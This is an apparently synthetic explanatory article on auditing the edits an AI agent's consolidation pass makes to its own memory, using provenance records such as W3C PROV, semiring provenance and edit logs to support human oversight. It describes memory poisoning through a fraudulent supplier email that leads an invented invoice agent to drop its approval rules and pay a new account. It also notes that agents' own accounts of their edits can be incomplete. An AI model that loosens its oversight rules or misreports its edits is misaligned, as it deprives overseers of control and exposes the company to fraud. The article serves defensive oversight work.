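# Auditing what an AI agent changes in its own memory: provenance records as a tool for human oversight

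## What a memory consolidation pass changes, and what an overseer needs to ask

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a browser, a mail client or a payment system and reading the results. The model's weights, the numbers set by training, stay the same from one task to the next, so the agent has to write down what it learns in order to keep it. Agent memory is the text an agent stores outside its weights and reads again in later sessions. Some developers also let a model reorganise that text in an unattended run called a consolidation pass, which adds, merges, rewrites and deletes entries. Auditing agent memory means finding out afterwards what such a pass changed, which sources it used and what effect the changes had. The overseer, the person or team answerable for what the agent does, is responsible for this audit. The overseer's main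 tool is provenance, a record of where each entry came from and the steps that produced it.

### Notes, stores and transcripts

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses the term "agent memory" narrowly in *The components of agent memory* (2026), an engineering article about its research published on 6 November. According to a long summary by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, *会做梦的AI，记性反而更好* (2026), the term means what Claude has learned from users and tasks and carries from one session to the next. It excludes retraining the weights, what a model picks up within a single conversation, and the summaries it writes of its own older messages to free up space.

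An agent's memory is often a folder of text files. On Claude Managed Agents, Anthropic's service for running agents, a developer attaches a memory store to a session, and the agent opens and saves notes in it with the same tools it uses for any other file. Anthropic's *Using agent memory* lists limits of 2,000 notes per store and about 25,000 tokens per note (a token is a word or a piece of one). A full store would therefore hold about 50 million tokens, far more than anyone is going to read. The transcript is a separate, full record of one session, including its messages, tool calls and results. A note records only how the agent interpreted events at the time.

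Agents write many of their notes in the middle of a job, before they know how it will turn out. *Dreams*, Anthropic's documentation for its consolidation feature, describes these writes as "local and incremental", so over many sessions a store collects duplicates, contradictions and stale entries. *Auto-Dreamer* (2026) describes a research system that works this way by design. After each session, a writer model appends new entries without searching the old ones, comparing sessions or rewriting anything. A separate consolidator later merges, corrects and forgets entries.

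Anthropic's tests with the video game Pokémon Red, which 机器之心 recounts, show how cluttered an agent's memory can get. Sonnet 3.7, an older Claude model, made a file for every battle, item and character it met. After about 10,000 steps it had 413 files in 225 folders and one of the game's badges. It was then starting its fourth "master" folder, and over the next 17 steps it created six files, deleted nine and did not move in the game. Fable 5, a much newer model, had nine files, one top-level page and four badges at about the same point. The newer model is probably also better at the game, so its notes probably don't explain the whole difference in badges.

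Stale notes can be worse than no notes. *Your AI Agent Remembers Everything. That's the Problem* (Bronsdon, 2026) cites a test in which an agent that only appended to its memory scored 0.21 after the facts had changed, while an agent with no memory scored 0.31. So there is a case for cleaning up memory, and an overseer who forbids it will hurt the agent's performance.

### One pass, step by step

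Anthropic calls its consolidation pass a dream. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic is letting Claude agents ‘dream’* (2026) dates the announcement to 6 May 2026, and the feature is still a research preview. Anthropic's launch post, *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026), describes dreaming as a scheduled process, so nobody needs to be at the keyboard when it runs.

According to Anthropic's documentation, a developer creates a dream with one request that names an existing memory store, between 1 and 100 past sessions, the model to use and, optionally, instructions. The service clones the store. The model then reads the notes alongside the session transcripts and reorganises the clone by merging duplicates, replacing stale or contradicted entries with the latest value, and adding new insights from the transcripts. The dream never modifies or deletes the original store.

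The instructions guide what the model reads closely, what it merges or drops, and how it lays out the result. Anthropic recommends using them for broad guidance, such as a topic to concentrate on or content to preserve unchanged. An instruction to edit a particular line ("change sentence X to Y") generally has no effect, because the pass synthesises a store from its inputs rather than editing the text line by line. An overseer can therefore ask a dream to leave all approval rules alone, and probably should, but the request does not guarantee that the rules will stay unchanged.

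A dream takes from minutes to a few hours, depending mostly on the number of transcripts. It runs as its own session, and a developer can watch live what it reads and writes. When it ends, the service archives the session, so a transcript of the pass remains. If the dream fails or is cancelled, the partly built output store stays as it was at that moment.

The developer can then attach the new store to future sessions, either in place of the old one or alongside it, or discard it. Anthropic suggests reviewing the output first, but its sample code gets the new store from the finished dream and attaches it to a new session in the next statement, so a team that copies the sample will run its agent on memory that no person has looked at. If the developer attaches both stores, the agent may find an old rule alongside its rewritten version.

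A little notation helps to show what an overseer would need in order to explain the result. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory in the Age of AI Agents*, divide the workings of agent memory into formation, evolution and retrieval. Evolution is the stage at which a system folds together redundant entries, settles conflicts and discards what seems of little use, and they write it as a function E that takes the store as it stands and returns the next one. A dream has more inputs than that. If M is the old store, T the transcripts, p the instructions and θ the model, the new store is

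M′ = E(M, T, p, θ).

Someone who opens only M′ sees the result but none of the four inputs. Dreams keeps M and the transcript of the run, and the job record lists the sessions, the instructions and the model. This is much better than overwriting notes in place. The service also logs every version of every note.

*MindMemOS* (2026) divides the work differently. A pass starts from recently added records and gathers existing memories about the same person, company or thing. One language model call checks that group for conflicts, duplicates and low-value content, and a second turns each problem into a plan to create, update, merge or archive entries. The plan is useful to an overseer because it exists before the memory is changed.

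### What dreaming corrects, and what it can drop

Anthropic's best example of a repair comes from the same Pokémon experiments, and 机器之心 describes it in some detail. The player has to cross Mt. Moon, a cave system with its entrance in the west and its exit in the east. A ledge near the entrance drops the player back onto the road already travelled. Claude used the Pokémon Center as its landmark, and at some point it wrongly noted that the building was on the eastern side. Claude left the building, recorded Mt. Moon as finished, and fell off the ledge.

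The researchers then ran a dream over the folder that held the wrong note. Claude compared the note with the session transcript, found the error and rewrote the entry. With the corrected folder, it returned to the mountain, crossed it and reached Cerulean, the next city. In the run that kept the wrong note, it ended up back on the earlier road three times, retreated to the town before the mountain and never reached Cerulean. This is an anecdote from one game, and the repair worked because the transcript happened to contain the right answer.

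Dreaming also improved results outside games. Claude dreamed over about 350,000 internal files from a software company, Stainless, and built a set of linked summary pages. Using only those pages to answer 25 test questions, it met 13% of the grading criteria after 2 dreaming sessions and 48% after 128. With both the pages and a search tool, it met 61%, compared with 53% with search alone.

But consolidation also loses information. In a simulated company takeover, several agents wrote to one shared table of contract terms at the same time. They overwrote one another, and the table summarised the terms badly and left some out. A legal briefing based on it covered 41 of the 57 facts the graders were looking for. Coverage rose after Claude revised the instructions for the pass so that each contract got its own page, written by a single agent and quoting the clauses word for word. The graders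 could count the missing facts because they had a list of what the briefing should contain, which the overseer of an ordinary memory store doesn't have.

### The four kinds of edit, in an invented example

A memory edit is a single change to the store, and there are four kinds. An addition creates an entry without replacing an earlier one. A merge replaces two or more entries with one. A rewrite replaces a single entry with new text, and a deletion removes an entry without replacing it.

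Suppose a company has an agent that handles its supplier invoices. Before a consolidation pass, the agent's memory store holds four entries: two from users, one from the agent's own observation, and one from an outside email. The pass makes one edit of each kind.

| Before the pass | Edit | After the pass | What is lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (A) "Ask Dana before paying any invoice over $5,000" (a user's instruction) | Rewrite | (A2) "Dana usually approves large invoices" | The duty to ask, the $5,000 threshold, and the fact that a user laid this down |
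| (B) "Acme invoices have been approved so far" (the agent's own observation); (C) "Acme has a new bank account, given in the email of 4 May" (an outside email) | Merge | (E) "Acme invoices are approved; pay to the new account" | The words "so far"; the email as the only source for the account, and its date |
| (D) "Dana is away until 1 June; Lee approves in her place" (a user) | Deletion, as stale | No entry | Lee's authority to approve, and the date on which it ends |
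| No entry | Addition | (F) "Supplier emails are a reliable source for payment details" | No text; the store gains a general rule with no stated basis |

None of the new entries looks alarming, and A2 may even be true if Dana does approve most of what reaches her. Before the pass, an agent with an $8,000 invoice from Acme would have found a rule to ask Dana, or Lee while she was away. After the pass, it would read that Acme's invoices are approved, that there is a new account to pay into, and that emails like the one that named the account should be trusted. If a fraudster sent the email of 4 May, an agent that followed these entries would send him the money.

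*Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, describes current systems as alternating between keeping everything and compressing so much that they lose "rare but vital facts". It lists as an open problem how to guarantee that safety-critical records survive consolidation. Entry A is such a record, and it is one short line in a store full of notes about suppliers.

*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a larger survey, covers agents whose behaviour depends on what they have stored from earlier sessions. It examines each stored item along six axes: authority, scope, mutability, provenance, recoverability and actionability. Actionability is whether an item serves as evidence, preference, policy, skill or executable commitment. In the invoice example, the pass changed the actionability of two items. It turned a policy (A) into evidence (A2), and evidence (C) into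 something close to an order to pay (E). A reviewer who checks only whether the sentences are still roughly true could miss both changes.

Ding and colleagues also coded 435 works in the field and found that research concentrates more on accumulating and retrieving stored state than on governing it, recovering it or giving it up. They call rollback, the undoing of a change and its consequences, the rarest capability. They offer the corpus as a scoped map rather than a full census, and they describe the skew as qualitative, so it should not be read as a ratio. The skew is plausible because benchmark scores reflect improvements in an agent's memory but not how well changes to that memory are recorded.

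### The overseer's questions

An overseer reviewing the memory store after a consolidation pass needs to know what changed, which sources and process produced the change, whether the change is justified, and what has relied on it since.

With Dreams, a reviewer can compare the memory folders from before and after the pass. A plain comparison shows that B and C are gone and E is new, but not that E replaced them, so the reviewer could easily mistake the merge for two deletions and an unrelated addition.

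Sources are harder to trace. E descends from B and C, and through C from an email that someone outside the company wrote. F has no ancestor in the old store, so its basis, if it has one, is in one of the transcripts. The dream's own transcript lists the files and sessions that the model opened, which narrows the search. But the model can open a file without drawing a sentence from it, and a pass over 100 sessions opens many files.

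The process includes the model, the instructions and the time of the run, and each can change how an overseer should judge an edit. Deleting D on 2 June is appropriate because the entry is out of date, but deleting it on 20 May, while it is still in force, removes from memory the only approver who is at work. If the developer told the pass to drop temporary notes, the fault lies more with the instruction than with the model.

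Whether a change is justified depends on what its sources support. The Mt. Moon repair checked a note against a transcript, and the same check would expose E, since B records past approvals and grants none for the future. It would not expose C, because the transcript of 4 May does contain an email with a new account number. The note copies the email accurately, but the email itself may be false. Comparing notes with transcripts catches an agent's note-taking mistakes, but somebody has to ring Acme on a number they already had to find out whether the account belongs to Acme. Anthropic warns developers about the same weakness: if an attacker's text gets into a store during one session, later sessions read it "as trusted memory".

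The last question, what has since relied on the change, becomes more urgent with time. Some agent software automatically loads the most important notes into every session. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, loads the first 200 lines or 25 KB of its main memory file, as 机器之心 reports, so a wrong entry in that portion reaches every later session. In other software, a note has an effect only when an agent opens it, so the overseer has to find the sessions that read E, the payments those sessions made, and any further notes they wrote based on it. Ding and colleagues count such outside commitments as part of what an agent must account for, and argue that each must remain traceable to the stored item that authorised it, which is E for a payment to Acme's new account.

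## What to record about each memory edit

To answer these questions for E, the software has to record more than the text of the store before and after a pass. It also has to record that B and C produced E, that C came from an email, and which model run merged them. Database researchers and the web's standards body worked out how to write such records long before today's AI agents, and recent research on agent memory borrows from their work.

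### The W3C vocabulary

In 2013 the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, published *PROV-DM*, a general model of provenance. It describes the history of a thing in terms of entities, activities and agents. An entity is anything "with some fixed aspects", such as a file, an email or an idea. An activity takes place over a period of time and uses or produces entities. An agent bears some responsibility for an activity, an entity or another agent's actions. Agents can be people, organisations or running software, so in PROV's sense Dana, her employer and the model are all agents.

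Because an entity has "fixed aspects", a memory entry whose text changes becomes a new entity. W3C gives the example of a car driven from Boston to Cambridge, which counts as one entity in Boston and another in Cambridge. A and A2 therefore need separate identifiers, even if the store keeps both under one file name.

Six relations do most of the work in an audit:

| Relation | Meaning | In the invoice example |
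| --- | --- | --- |
| used(activity, entity) | The activity began to make use of the entity | The pass read C |
| wasGeneratedBy(entity, activity) | The activity finished producing the entity | The pass wrote E |
| wasDerivedFrom(new, old) | The old entity affected the new one | E came partly from C |
| wasInvalidatedBy(entity, activity) | The activity ended the entity's life | The pass deleted D |
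| wasAttributedTo(entity, agent) | The agent bears some responsibility for the entity | A user laid down A |
| actedOnBehalfOf(delegate, principal) | The delegate worked for the principal, who stays partly responsible | The model ran for the finance team |

Use is necessary for derivation but does not prove it. W3C notes that if a painter mixes a colour that never reaches the canvas, we would not normally say the painting derives from that colour. Similarly, a pass that opens D and then writes A2 has used D, but A2 may not draw on it at all. The standard deliberately leaves open how to establish that something was derived from what was used.

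### The four edits written out

Suppose the pass ran at two in the morning on 20 May, under instructions from the finance team to tidy up old notes. In PROV-N, the notation that W3C designed for human readers, the run looks like this (simplified by leaving out the prefixes on names):

```
activity(pass, 2026-05-20T02:00:00, 2026-05-20T02:40:00)
agent(model, [ prov:type='prov:SoftwareAgent' ])
agent(financeTeam, [ prov:type='prov:Organization' ])
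entity(instructions, [ prov:type='prov:Plan' ])
wasAssociatedWith(pass, model, instructions)
actedOnBehalfOf(model, financeTeam, pass)
```

The wasAssociatedWith line connects the run to the model and to a plan, which lists the steps the model was supposed to follow. Because the plan is an entity, it can have its own history, including who last changed the instructions.

The rewrite of A takes three statements:

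```
wasGeneratedBy(A2, pass, 2026-05-20T02:31:00)
wasDerivedFrom(A2, A, [ prov:type='prov:Revision' ])
wasInvalidatedBy(A, pass, 2026-05-20T02:31:00, [ reason="reworded" ])
```

In PROV, a "revision" is a subtype of derivation in which the new version keeps substantial content from the original. A2 still mentions Dana and the large invoices but drops the duty to ask, so it is debatable whether A2 counts as a revision. PROV has no test for this, so whoever writes the record decides whether to use the label.

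The merge needs more:

```
wasGeneratedBy(E, pass, 2026-05-20T02:33:00)
wasDerivedFrom(E, B)
wasDerivedFrom(E, C)
wasInvalidatedBy(B, pass, 2026-05-20T02:33:00, [ reason="merged into E" ])
wasInvalidatedBy(C, pass, 2026-05-20T02:33:00, [ reason="merged into E" ])
```

An earlier statement, wasDerivedFrom(C, email4May), completes the path from E to an outside source, the email. If the software could store only one derivation link for E, that link would have to point to either B or C. If it pointed to B, the agent's own observation, E would look like something the agent had learned for itself, and the path to the email would be lost.

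A deletion creates nothing, so there is no new entity to which anyone could attach a derivation link. It needs a record of its own:

```
wasInvalidatedBy(D, pass, 2026-05-20T02:34:00, [ reason="stale" ])
```

PROV has no dedicated field for the reason a memory was deleted, but a free attribute can hold it. W3C gives the example of a Picasso lost in an air crash, where the attribute reads "plane accident". Besides the entity, a deletion record needs only one of an identifier, an activity, a time or an attribute, so it can be valid without giving a reason or the run responsible. A team that wants reasons has to make the field compulsory itself. On a service that leaves the old store intact, as Anthropic's does, the record must also name the store, because the deleted memory is missing from the new store but remains in the old one. PROV can treat each store as a collection with its own members.

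F has a wasGeneratedBy statement like the others. Its derivation link should lead to a passage in a transcript, if the pass based F on one. A missing link is also useful, because an overseer can search for every new entry without one and start the review there.

These links form a lineage graph, with an arrow from each source to every entry derived from it (PROV draws its arrows the other way, from result to source). A program can check this graph for consistency. *Constraints of the PROV Data Model*, a companion document, defines a valid record as one that represents a consistent history. For instance, PROV requires that any use of an entity come before its invalidation. If the log shows a session reading D from the new store on 25 May, either the session had the wrong store attached or the log is faulty. But a record that derives E from B alone is just as consistent as the true one, so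 passing the check is only weak evidence that the record is accurate.

The source of each record also matters. The storage software can observe that the pass wrote E at 02:33, but only the model can report that it deleted D because D was stale, and the model may be wrong about the reason. PROV lets a team group statements into a named bundle and attribute the bundle to an agent, so the team can keep the model's explanations in one bundle and the software's observations in another.

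### Why-, where- and how-provenance

Two derivation links show that E came from B and C, but not whether E needs both or either one is enough. An overseer has to know this once C turns out to be false. Database theory offers exact ways to record the difference.

*Why and Where* (Buneman, Khanna and Tan, 2001) distinguishes two kinds of provenance for a database query result. Why-provenance is the source data that influenced the result's existence, and where-provenance is the location from which the query extracted it.

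*Provenance in Databases* (Cheney, Chiticariu and Tan, 2009) explains why-provenance through witnesses. A witness is a set of source records that is enough to guarantee that a result appears. In the paper's example, a travel site keeps agencies in one table and tours in another, and a query finds the agencies that offer boat tours. BayTours qualifies through its agency record, t1, and either of its boat tours, t5 or t6, so its why-provenance is {{t1, t5}, {t1, t6}}. A plain list, {t1, t5, t6}, wouldn't show that one boat tour is enough. For E as the pass wrote it, the why-provenance is {{B, C}}, a single witness containing both notes.

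Where-provenance traces copied values to their source. The name "Dana" in A2 comes from A, but the word "usually" is not in A, so a word-by-word trace would mark it as added by the pass. This method is limited with language models because they paraphrase, and a copied value must equal the original. It works best for names, amounts and account numbers, which are also what a fraudster would want to change.

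Green, Karvounarakis and Tannen (2007), in *Provenance Semirings*, went further and wrote each result's history as a polynomial. Every source gets a symbol. Multiplication stands for joint use, where the result needs both sources, and addition for alternatives, where either will do. A source that is absent has the value 0. The rules are those of school algebra without subtraction: multiplication distributes over addition, and 0 · a = 0. For the merged entry,

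E = B · C.

If Acme says it never sent the email, the overseer sets C to zero and gets E = B · 0 = 0. The whole entry loses its support, including the half about past approvals, which never depended on the email. If the pass had written separate entries from B and C, only the one about the bank account would lose its support. Merging unrelated statements makes later repairs less precise, which is a good reason to instruct a pass to keep them separate.

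Now suppose that on 10 May Dana had rung Acme on a number already in the company's files, confirmed the new account, and had the agent note it as P. The half of E about the account would have two independent derivations:

E = B · (C + P) = B · C + B · P.

Setting C to zero leaves E = B · P, so the entry survives. Setting B to zero removes the entry, because both terms contain B. A flat list of sources, {B, C, P}, doesn't show whether the entry survives without C. The same list would fit an entry that depended on all three notes, B · C · P, which would not survive without C.

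The result depends on P being independent. If Dana had only forwarded the same email, e, then C and P would both come from e, C + P would become e + e = 2e, and setting e to zero would remove both. An agent that notes one fraudulent email in five sessions has five notes but one source, so each symbol has to stand for an original source rather than a note.

Green and colleagues give a database example of the same loss of information. Two rows in a query's result both depend on source records r and s. The first row's polynomial is 2s² + rs, which means it has three derivations, two that use s twice and one that uses r and s together. The second row's polynomial is 2r² + rs. If r is untrustworthy and is set to zero, the first row keeps 2s² and the second vanishes, even though both rows had the same list of sources. Green and colleagues call the fuller record "how-provenance". Cheney and colleagues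 point out that you can always work out the witnesses from the polynomial, but not always the reverse. For memory audits the witnesses are probably enough, since an overseer seldom needs to know that a pass used a note twice.

A team can also substitute values other than zero into the expression. In a conference talk, *The Semiring Framework for Database Provenance*, Tannen (2017) shows how to calculate confidence by multiplying the values of sources used together and taking the maximum over alternatives. If B has a confidence of 0.9, C 0.2 and P 0.8, then E scores 0.18 from B and C alone, and max(0.18, 0.72) = 0.72 with Dana's call. The same expression can give a secrecy level if a product takes the stricter label and a sum takes the looser one. The scores are only as good as the numbers somebody assigned to the sources, but a team can record the expression once and apply several policies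 to it.

This theory is hard to apply to agent memory. A database computes the polynomial from a query whose operations are exactly defined, but a language model merges notes by no fixed operation, so someone, perhaps the model itself, has to assert that E is B · C. Databases have this problem too. Cheney and colleagues show that two queries that always return the same rows can give those rows different provenance.

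The other obstacle is tracking results that hold because something else is missing, a problem Tannen calls negative information and lists as unsolved. After the pass, the agent pays an $8,000 invoice without asking anyone, partly because entries A and D are gone. No expression built from the remaining entries contains A or D, so the algebra can't replace a separate record of each deletion.

### Prompts, responses and decisions

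PROV has terms for people, programs and documents, but no special terms for a prompt or a model's reply. *PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) adds them. An AIAgent is a type of PROV agent, and an AgentTool is one execution of a tool by that agent. The tool execution draws on one or more AIModelInvocations, each of which uses a Prompt and an AIModel and generates ResponseData. The AIModel records the model's name, provider and settings such as temperature (how much randomness goes into its choice of words). The agent's decision is an ordinary data entity, so the same graph can hold it alongside the sensor reading before it and the action after it.

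They built the system for a laboratory that prints metal parts layer by layer. A physics model simulates the options for the next layer, a program scores them, and an agent using GPT-4o picks one. Each choice feeds into the next, and a print can run to thousands of layers, so one error can affect many later choices. With the graph, a user can retrieve the prompt and response behind a strange choice, trace it back to the original sensor data, or find every later decision it affected. An overseer would want to run the same queries for E.

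Souza and colleagues' evaluation was preliminary. They used a workflow that imitated the printing process because the live link between the sensors and the simulation was still under development. They showed that the queries work on the graph but did not measure how many errors a user would find with it. Their software recorded only the agent's name and identifier, though the data model can also hold version details.

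If a consolidation pass puts the whole store in one prompt and returns A2, E and F in one response, the graph connects all three new entries to everything in the prompt. It identifies the model call that produced E but does not single out B and C as E's sources. Each entry therefore needs its own derivation links in addition to the record of the model call. Handling one small group of notes per call, as MindMemOS does, makes the sources easier to identify because each prompt contains fewer candidates.

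### Keeping sources and status out of the text

The merge could drop C's mention of the email because this provenance was stored in the memory's text. It would have survived in a separate field that the model can't edit.

A single source field is not enough. *MIRIX (2025)*, a memory system for agents, gives some types of entry a source field with values such as "user_provided" or "inferred from conversation". Such a value would work for A or D, but any single value would misdescribe E, because one of its parents was observed by the agent and the other came from an outsider.

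Zep (2026), a company that sells agent memory, says its product keeps each original message, document or record word for word as an "episode" and links every derived fact to the episodes that contributed to it. When two entries merge, the result keeps the links of both. When new information contradicts a fact, the old fact stays in the graph, and the software records which episode displaced it and when. It stores the dates for which a fact was true separately from the date on which the system learned it. An entry like D could record its end date this way.

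When a fact has several parents, the application chooses for each query how many of them must be trustworthy. Zep gives two medical examples. A warning about a penicillin allergy should appear if any source mentions it, because missing it could kill the patient. A note that the patient has consented to a procedure should count only if every source is verified. E is like the consent note, because acting on it wrongly sends money to a stranger.

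When a source is removed, Zep deletes a fact only if no remaining episode supports it. This rule treats the parents as alternatives, which Green's algebra represents as a sum. It is right for an allergy that three documents each establish. Applied to E, however, it would keep the entry, including the new account, after the email was removed, because B would still support it. Links to several sources are better than a link to one, but the record also needs to show which sources support the entry only in combination.

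The record should also keep a memory's status separate from its wording. In *Memory of Memory*, Qin and Lu (2026) point out that an agent has to know which of its notes currently holds. Their system, Provenant Memory, stores raw observations as evidence nodes and the values derived from them as version nodes. Each version has a status, such as active, contested, superseded (true once, now out of date) or contradicted (wrong all along). Links connect a version to its evidence, to the version it replaced and to any rival. A new observation can replace the current value, dispute it, mark it as wrong, withdraw it, settle an earlier dispute, or add support. A withdrawal leaves a tombstone marking what was removed, and the old version stays in the graph.

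Links to replaced versions let the system reverse a mistake. In one of Qin and Lu's examples, a client's budget goes from $30,000 to $50,000, and a week later the user calls the higher figure an error without repeating the lower one. A store that overwrote the old figure can't restore it. Qin and Lu tested this with 140 cases in a simulated household, where the agent had to report an object's location. After a wrong update and a retraction, the system restored the earlier location every time the wrong update had been stored, but never did so when they switched off retention. When two reports disagreed and a later check resolved the conflict, the system gave the right location 97.9% of the time, compared with 57.1% for a store of raw messages.

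These were controlled tests in which events arrived in order and the latest one normally took precedence. A fraudster's email would also be the latest information about Acme's account. The model would have to mark the new account as contested and keep the old one in force until somebody rings Acme, and nothing guarantees that it would. The software also had trouble with ordinary conversation. Even with a larger model extracting the facts, it filed 20,141 facts under 18,050 separate headings, because it often failed to recognise that two phrasings referred to the same subject. As a result, outdated values remained under other headings.

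Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Provenance-Role Collapse in Long-Term Agents via Typed Memory Representation*, concentrate on the difference between what a source contains and what a model concluded from it. "Provenance-role collapse" is their term for the failure in which a store mixes the two as plain text. Their system, MemIR, keeps verbatim passages, retrieval cues (names, dates and topics) and claims as separate types, and only claims can serve as facts. Every claim x must name its supporting passages:

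∅ ≠ sup(x) ⊆ S,

where S is the set of verbatim passages and sup(x) the ones behind x. The set may not be empty. F could not enter such a store until the pass had named a passage for it.

The rule ensures that F has a citation, but not that the citation supports F. A pass could cite the fraudulent email itself, though a reviewer would at least see the email next to the claim. The types also don't separate instructions from factual claims, a distinction that matters in the invoice example. A is an instruction, so filing it under "claims" is already a step towards A2.

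Separate types seem to help the agent. On BEAM-100K, a test with 400 questions about long conversations, MemIR averaged 48.3 points and the best competing system averaged 40.7. On LoCoMo, another such test, MemIR scored highest in most categories, but on questions that combine several facts it scored 70.2, against 74.8 for the strongest competing system using the same model. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that writing the extra structure takes more computation. Neither they nor Qin and Lu tested whether these records help a person find bad edits faster.

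### A minimum record

An overseer can answer the questions about a memory edit from eleven fields. The last column gives each field's value for the merge of B and C.

| Field | Question it answers | Value for E |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Edit, pass and store identifiers | Which run made the change, where, and what else did it change? | The merge in the invoice store, pass of 20 May |
| Operation | Did the pass add, merge, rewrite or delete? | Merge |
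| Old entries, with version and full text | What could the agent read before? | B and C, word for word |
| New entry, with version and full text | What will it read now? | E, version 1 |
| Source sets | Which sources together are enough to support the new text? | {B, C}, with a link from C to the email |
| Origin and kind of each source | Who supplied it, and is it an instruction, an observation or a report? | B: the agent's observation; C: an outsider's report |
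| Times | When did the edit happen, and for what period should the entry hold? | 20 May, 02:33; no end date |
| Process | Which model, settings, instructions, prompt and response produced the text? | The model version and links to the stored call |
| Responsible party | For whom did the pass run? | The finance team |
| Reason, and who gave it | Why did the pass make this edit? | "Both notes concern Acme", from the model |
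| Status of every entry involved | Is it current, superseded, contested, wrong or deleted? | E current; B and C superseded |

*MRMS (2026)*, a design for long-lived agents, records similar fields for each memory: a layer, a short claim, a form suited to search, source and time, provenance, scope, confidence and revision history. Scope, the subject and task for which the agent may use an entry, is worth adding where several agents share a store. Confidence is optional, because a model's score for its own note is another claim to check. The edit record should also be stored outside the entry it describes. If D's history were stored inside D, software that deleted D could easily delete its history too.

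Each later session also has to log the identifier and version of every entry it read, because the fields don't cover what happened after the edit. PROV expresses this with a statement such as used(session, E). Adding signatures and hashes makes later changes to the record detectable.

For D, the same form produces a tombstone. The old text is "Dana is away until 1 June; Lee approves in her place", the source is a user's instruction, and the entry should hold until 1 June. The new entry is blank, the status is deleted, and the model's reason is "stale". Because the record includes both the end date and the time of the edit, a reviewer or a short program can detect that the pass deleted the instruction twelve days early.

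## Where to capture the record so that edits are not missed

The eleven fields help an overseer only if some program fills them in for every edit, including edits that nobody planned. A developer can collect them from the agent's own account of its work, the interface through which it writes to memory, the file system or database underneath, or copies of the store made before and after a pass. No single capture point supplies every field, so a team has to combine them.

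### The four capture points

*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how researchers record agents' behaviour, sorts the links in a provenance graph by how they were created. The software running the agent records "instrumented" links as it works, a person or a model adds "inferred" links afterwards, and the agent itself reports "declared" links. Wang and colleagues rate declared links the weakest, because a model may cite a passage it did not use or act on a note it never mentions.

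The agent's own account is easy to collect and is usually the only source of reasons for its edits. After the invoice pass, it might read: "Merged two Acme notes, reworded the note about Dana, removed an old absence notice." This is more or less true, but it leaves out F, and a reader would not guess that A is no longer a rule. A team should keep the account for its reasons and get the list of edits from another source.

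The memory interface is the set of commands for reading and writing entries. A log kept there can record the time, session and exact text of each call, including reads. The developer can also design the commands to collect provenance, for instance by adding a merge command that fails unless the caller lists the old entries. If the interface has only create, update and delete, the merge of B and C is logged as three unrelated calls. The log also misses edits made outside the interface, such as those made by a developer's script or by an agent that opens the file from a command line.

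Logging in the file system or database records writes from all of these programs, as long as the writes reach the storage. On Anthropic's cloud service, the file system also rejects writes to a store that the developer attached as read-only. When a customer runs the agent on its own machines, a worker program downloads a copy of the store and keeps it in sync. If the agent rewrites a note twice between syncs, the service probably receives only the second version. Storage-level logs also don't include the reason for an edit or the source of the new information.

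Snapshots, complete copies of the store from before and after the pass, show the net change however the edits were made. They can't show the order of the edits, who made them, or an entry that the pass added and then removed. Dreams supplies both copies automatically because it works on a clone. But a dream may take hours, and other sessions can still write to the old store during that time. A note added after the cloning will be missing from the new store, so comparing the new store with the latest version of the old one would make it look as if the dream had deleted the note. The "before" copy should therefore date from the moment of cloning.

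| Capture point | Record of the invoice pass | What it leaves out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent's own account | "Merged two Acme notes", perhaps with a reason | F, and the change in A's meaning |
| Memory interface | One update, three deletions and two additions, each with a time and a session | Edits by another route; the link from B and C to E, unless a merge command demands it |
| File system or database | The same six writes, plus any by scripts or by hand | Reasons and sources |
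| Snapshots | A, B, C and D before; A2, E and F after | Order, time and author of the edits; short-lived entries |

A team with both a log and snapshots can check one against the other. A small program takes the old store, applies the logged edits in order, and compares the result with the new store. In the invoice example, the six writes should turn {A, B, C, D} into exactly {A2, E, F}. If the new store contains F and the computed one does not, something wrote F without logging it. This test takes little compute and needs no language model.

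### The planned procedure and the record of what ran

Scientists had a similar problem long before AI agents, when they began to chain programs together, with each one working on the previous one's output. In Kepler, a scientist draws the procedure as a diagram of connected components, and the software runs it. VisTrails works in much the same way but also keeps earlier versions of the diagram, so a researcher can look up how the procedure changed. noWorkflow runs an ordinary Python script instead of a diagram and records the functions the script calls, the files it opens and the libraries it depends on.

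Researchers distinguish prospective provenance, the planned procedure, from retrospective provenance, the record of one particular run. For the invoice pass, the plan is the finance team's reasonable instruction to tidy up old notes. Only the record of the run shows that the model applied that instruction to D on 20 May, while Lee was still standing in for Dana.

In Kepler, the diagram fixes in advance which output goes into which step. A consolidation pass has no such diagram, because the model decides during the run which notes to open and what to write. noWorkflow is a closer precedent, since it builds its record from the execution. But a record of function calls stops at the call to the model, so, like the PROV-AGENT graph, it can't single out B and C as the sources of E.

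In *AgentTrails*, Wu, Castelo and colleagues (2026) try to recover these dependencies afterwards from an agent's ordinary log. Such a log lists tool calls in time order, which doesn't reliably show which calls depend on which. A call may use a file from many steps earlier, and consecutive calls may be unrelated.

Their software begins with exact matches. It collects the strings that identify each tool's output, such as file names, paths, web addresses and record numbers. It then draws a link from an output e to a later call c whenever

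K(e) ∩ refs(c) ≠ ∅,

where K(e) is the set of strings that identify e, and refs(c) is the set of references in the call's arguments. Weaker evidence, such as a search term that appears in both places, produces only a candidate link. A language model then proposes corrections to the graph, and the software accepts those that refer to real items, respect the order of time and connect items of the right type. The finished graph keeps exact links, candidates and the model's corrections distinguishable, so a reader can discount the guesses.

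The exact rule could miss links in the invoice pass. Suppose the log contains a call that opens B, another that opens C, and a third that writes E. The third call contains the path and text of E but need not name the files of B and C, and if it doesn't, the rule links neither to E. The shared words "Acme" and "new account" would make B and C candidate sources for E, along with every other note about Acme that the pass had opened. The method suits work in which one tool passes a named file to the next, as in one of Wu and colleagues' demonstrations, where an agent loads two sets of cancer data, filters them, joins them and analyses the result.

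AgentTrails can also overlay several runs. It groups similar tool calls across the logs and counts how many runs contain each step, which makes rare branches easy to spot. An overseer reviewing thirty nightly passes could use this to find the one night when the pass deleted approval rules.

The evidence is thin so far. Wu and colleagues marked 234 true links by hand in 10 logs and call their early results promising, but they give no accuracy figure. Reconstruction is useful for old logs and for agents whose software a team can't change. A team that controls its consolidation code should record the sources during the merge so it doesn't have to guess them later.

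### Anthropic's version log

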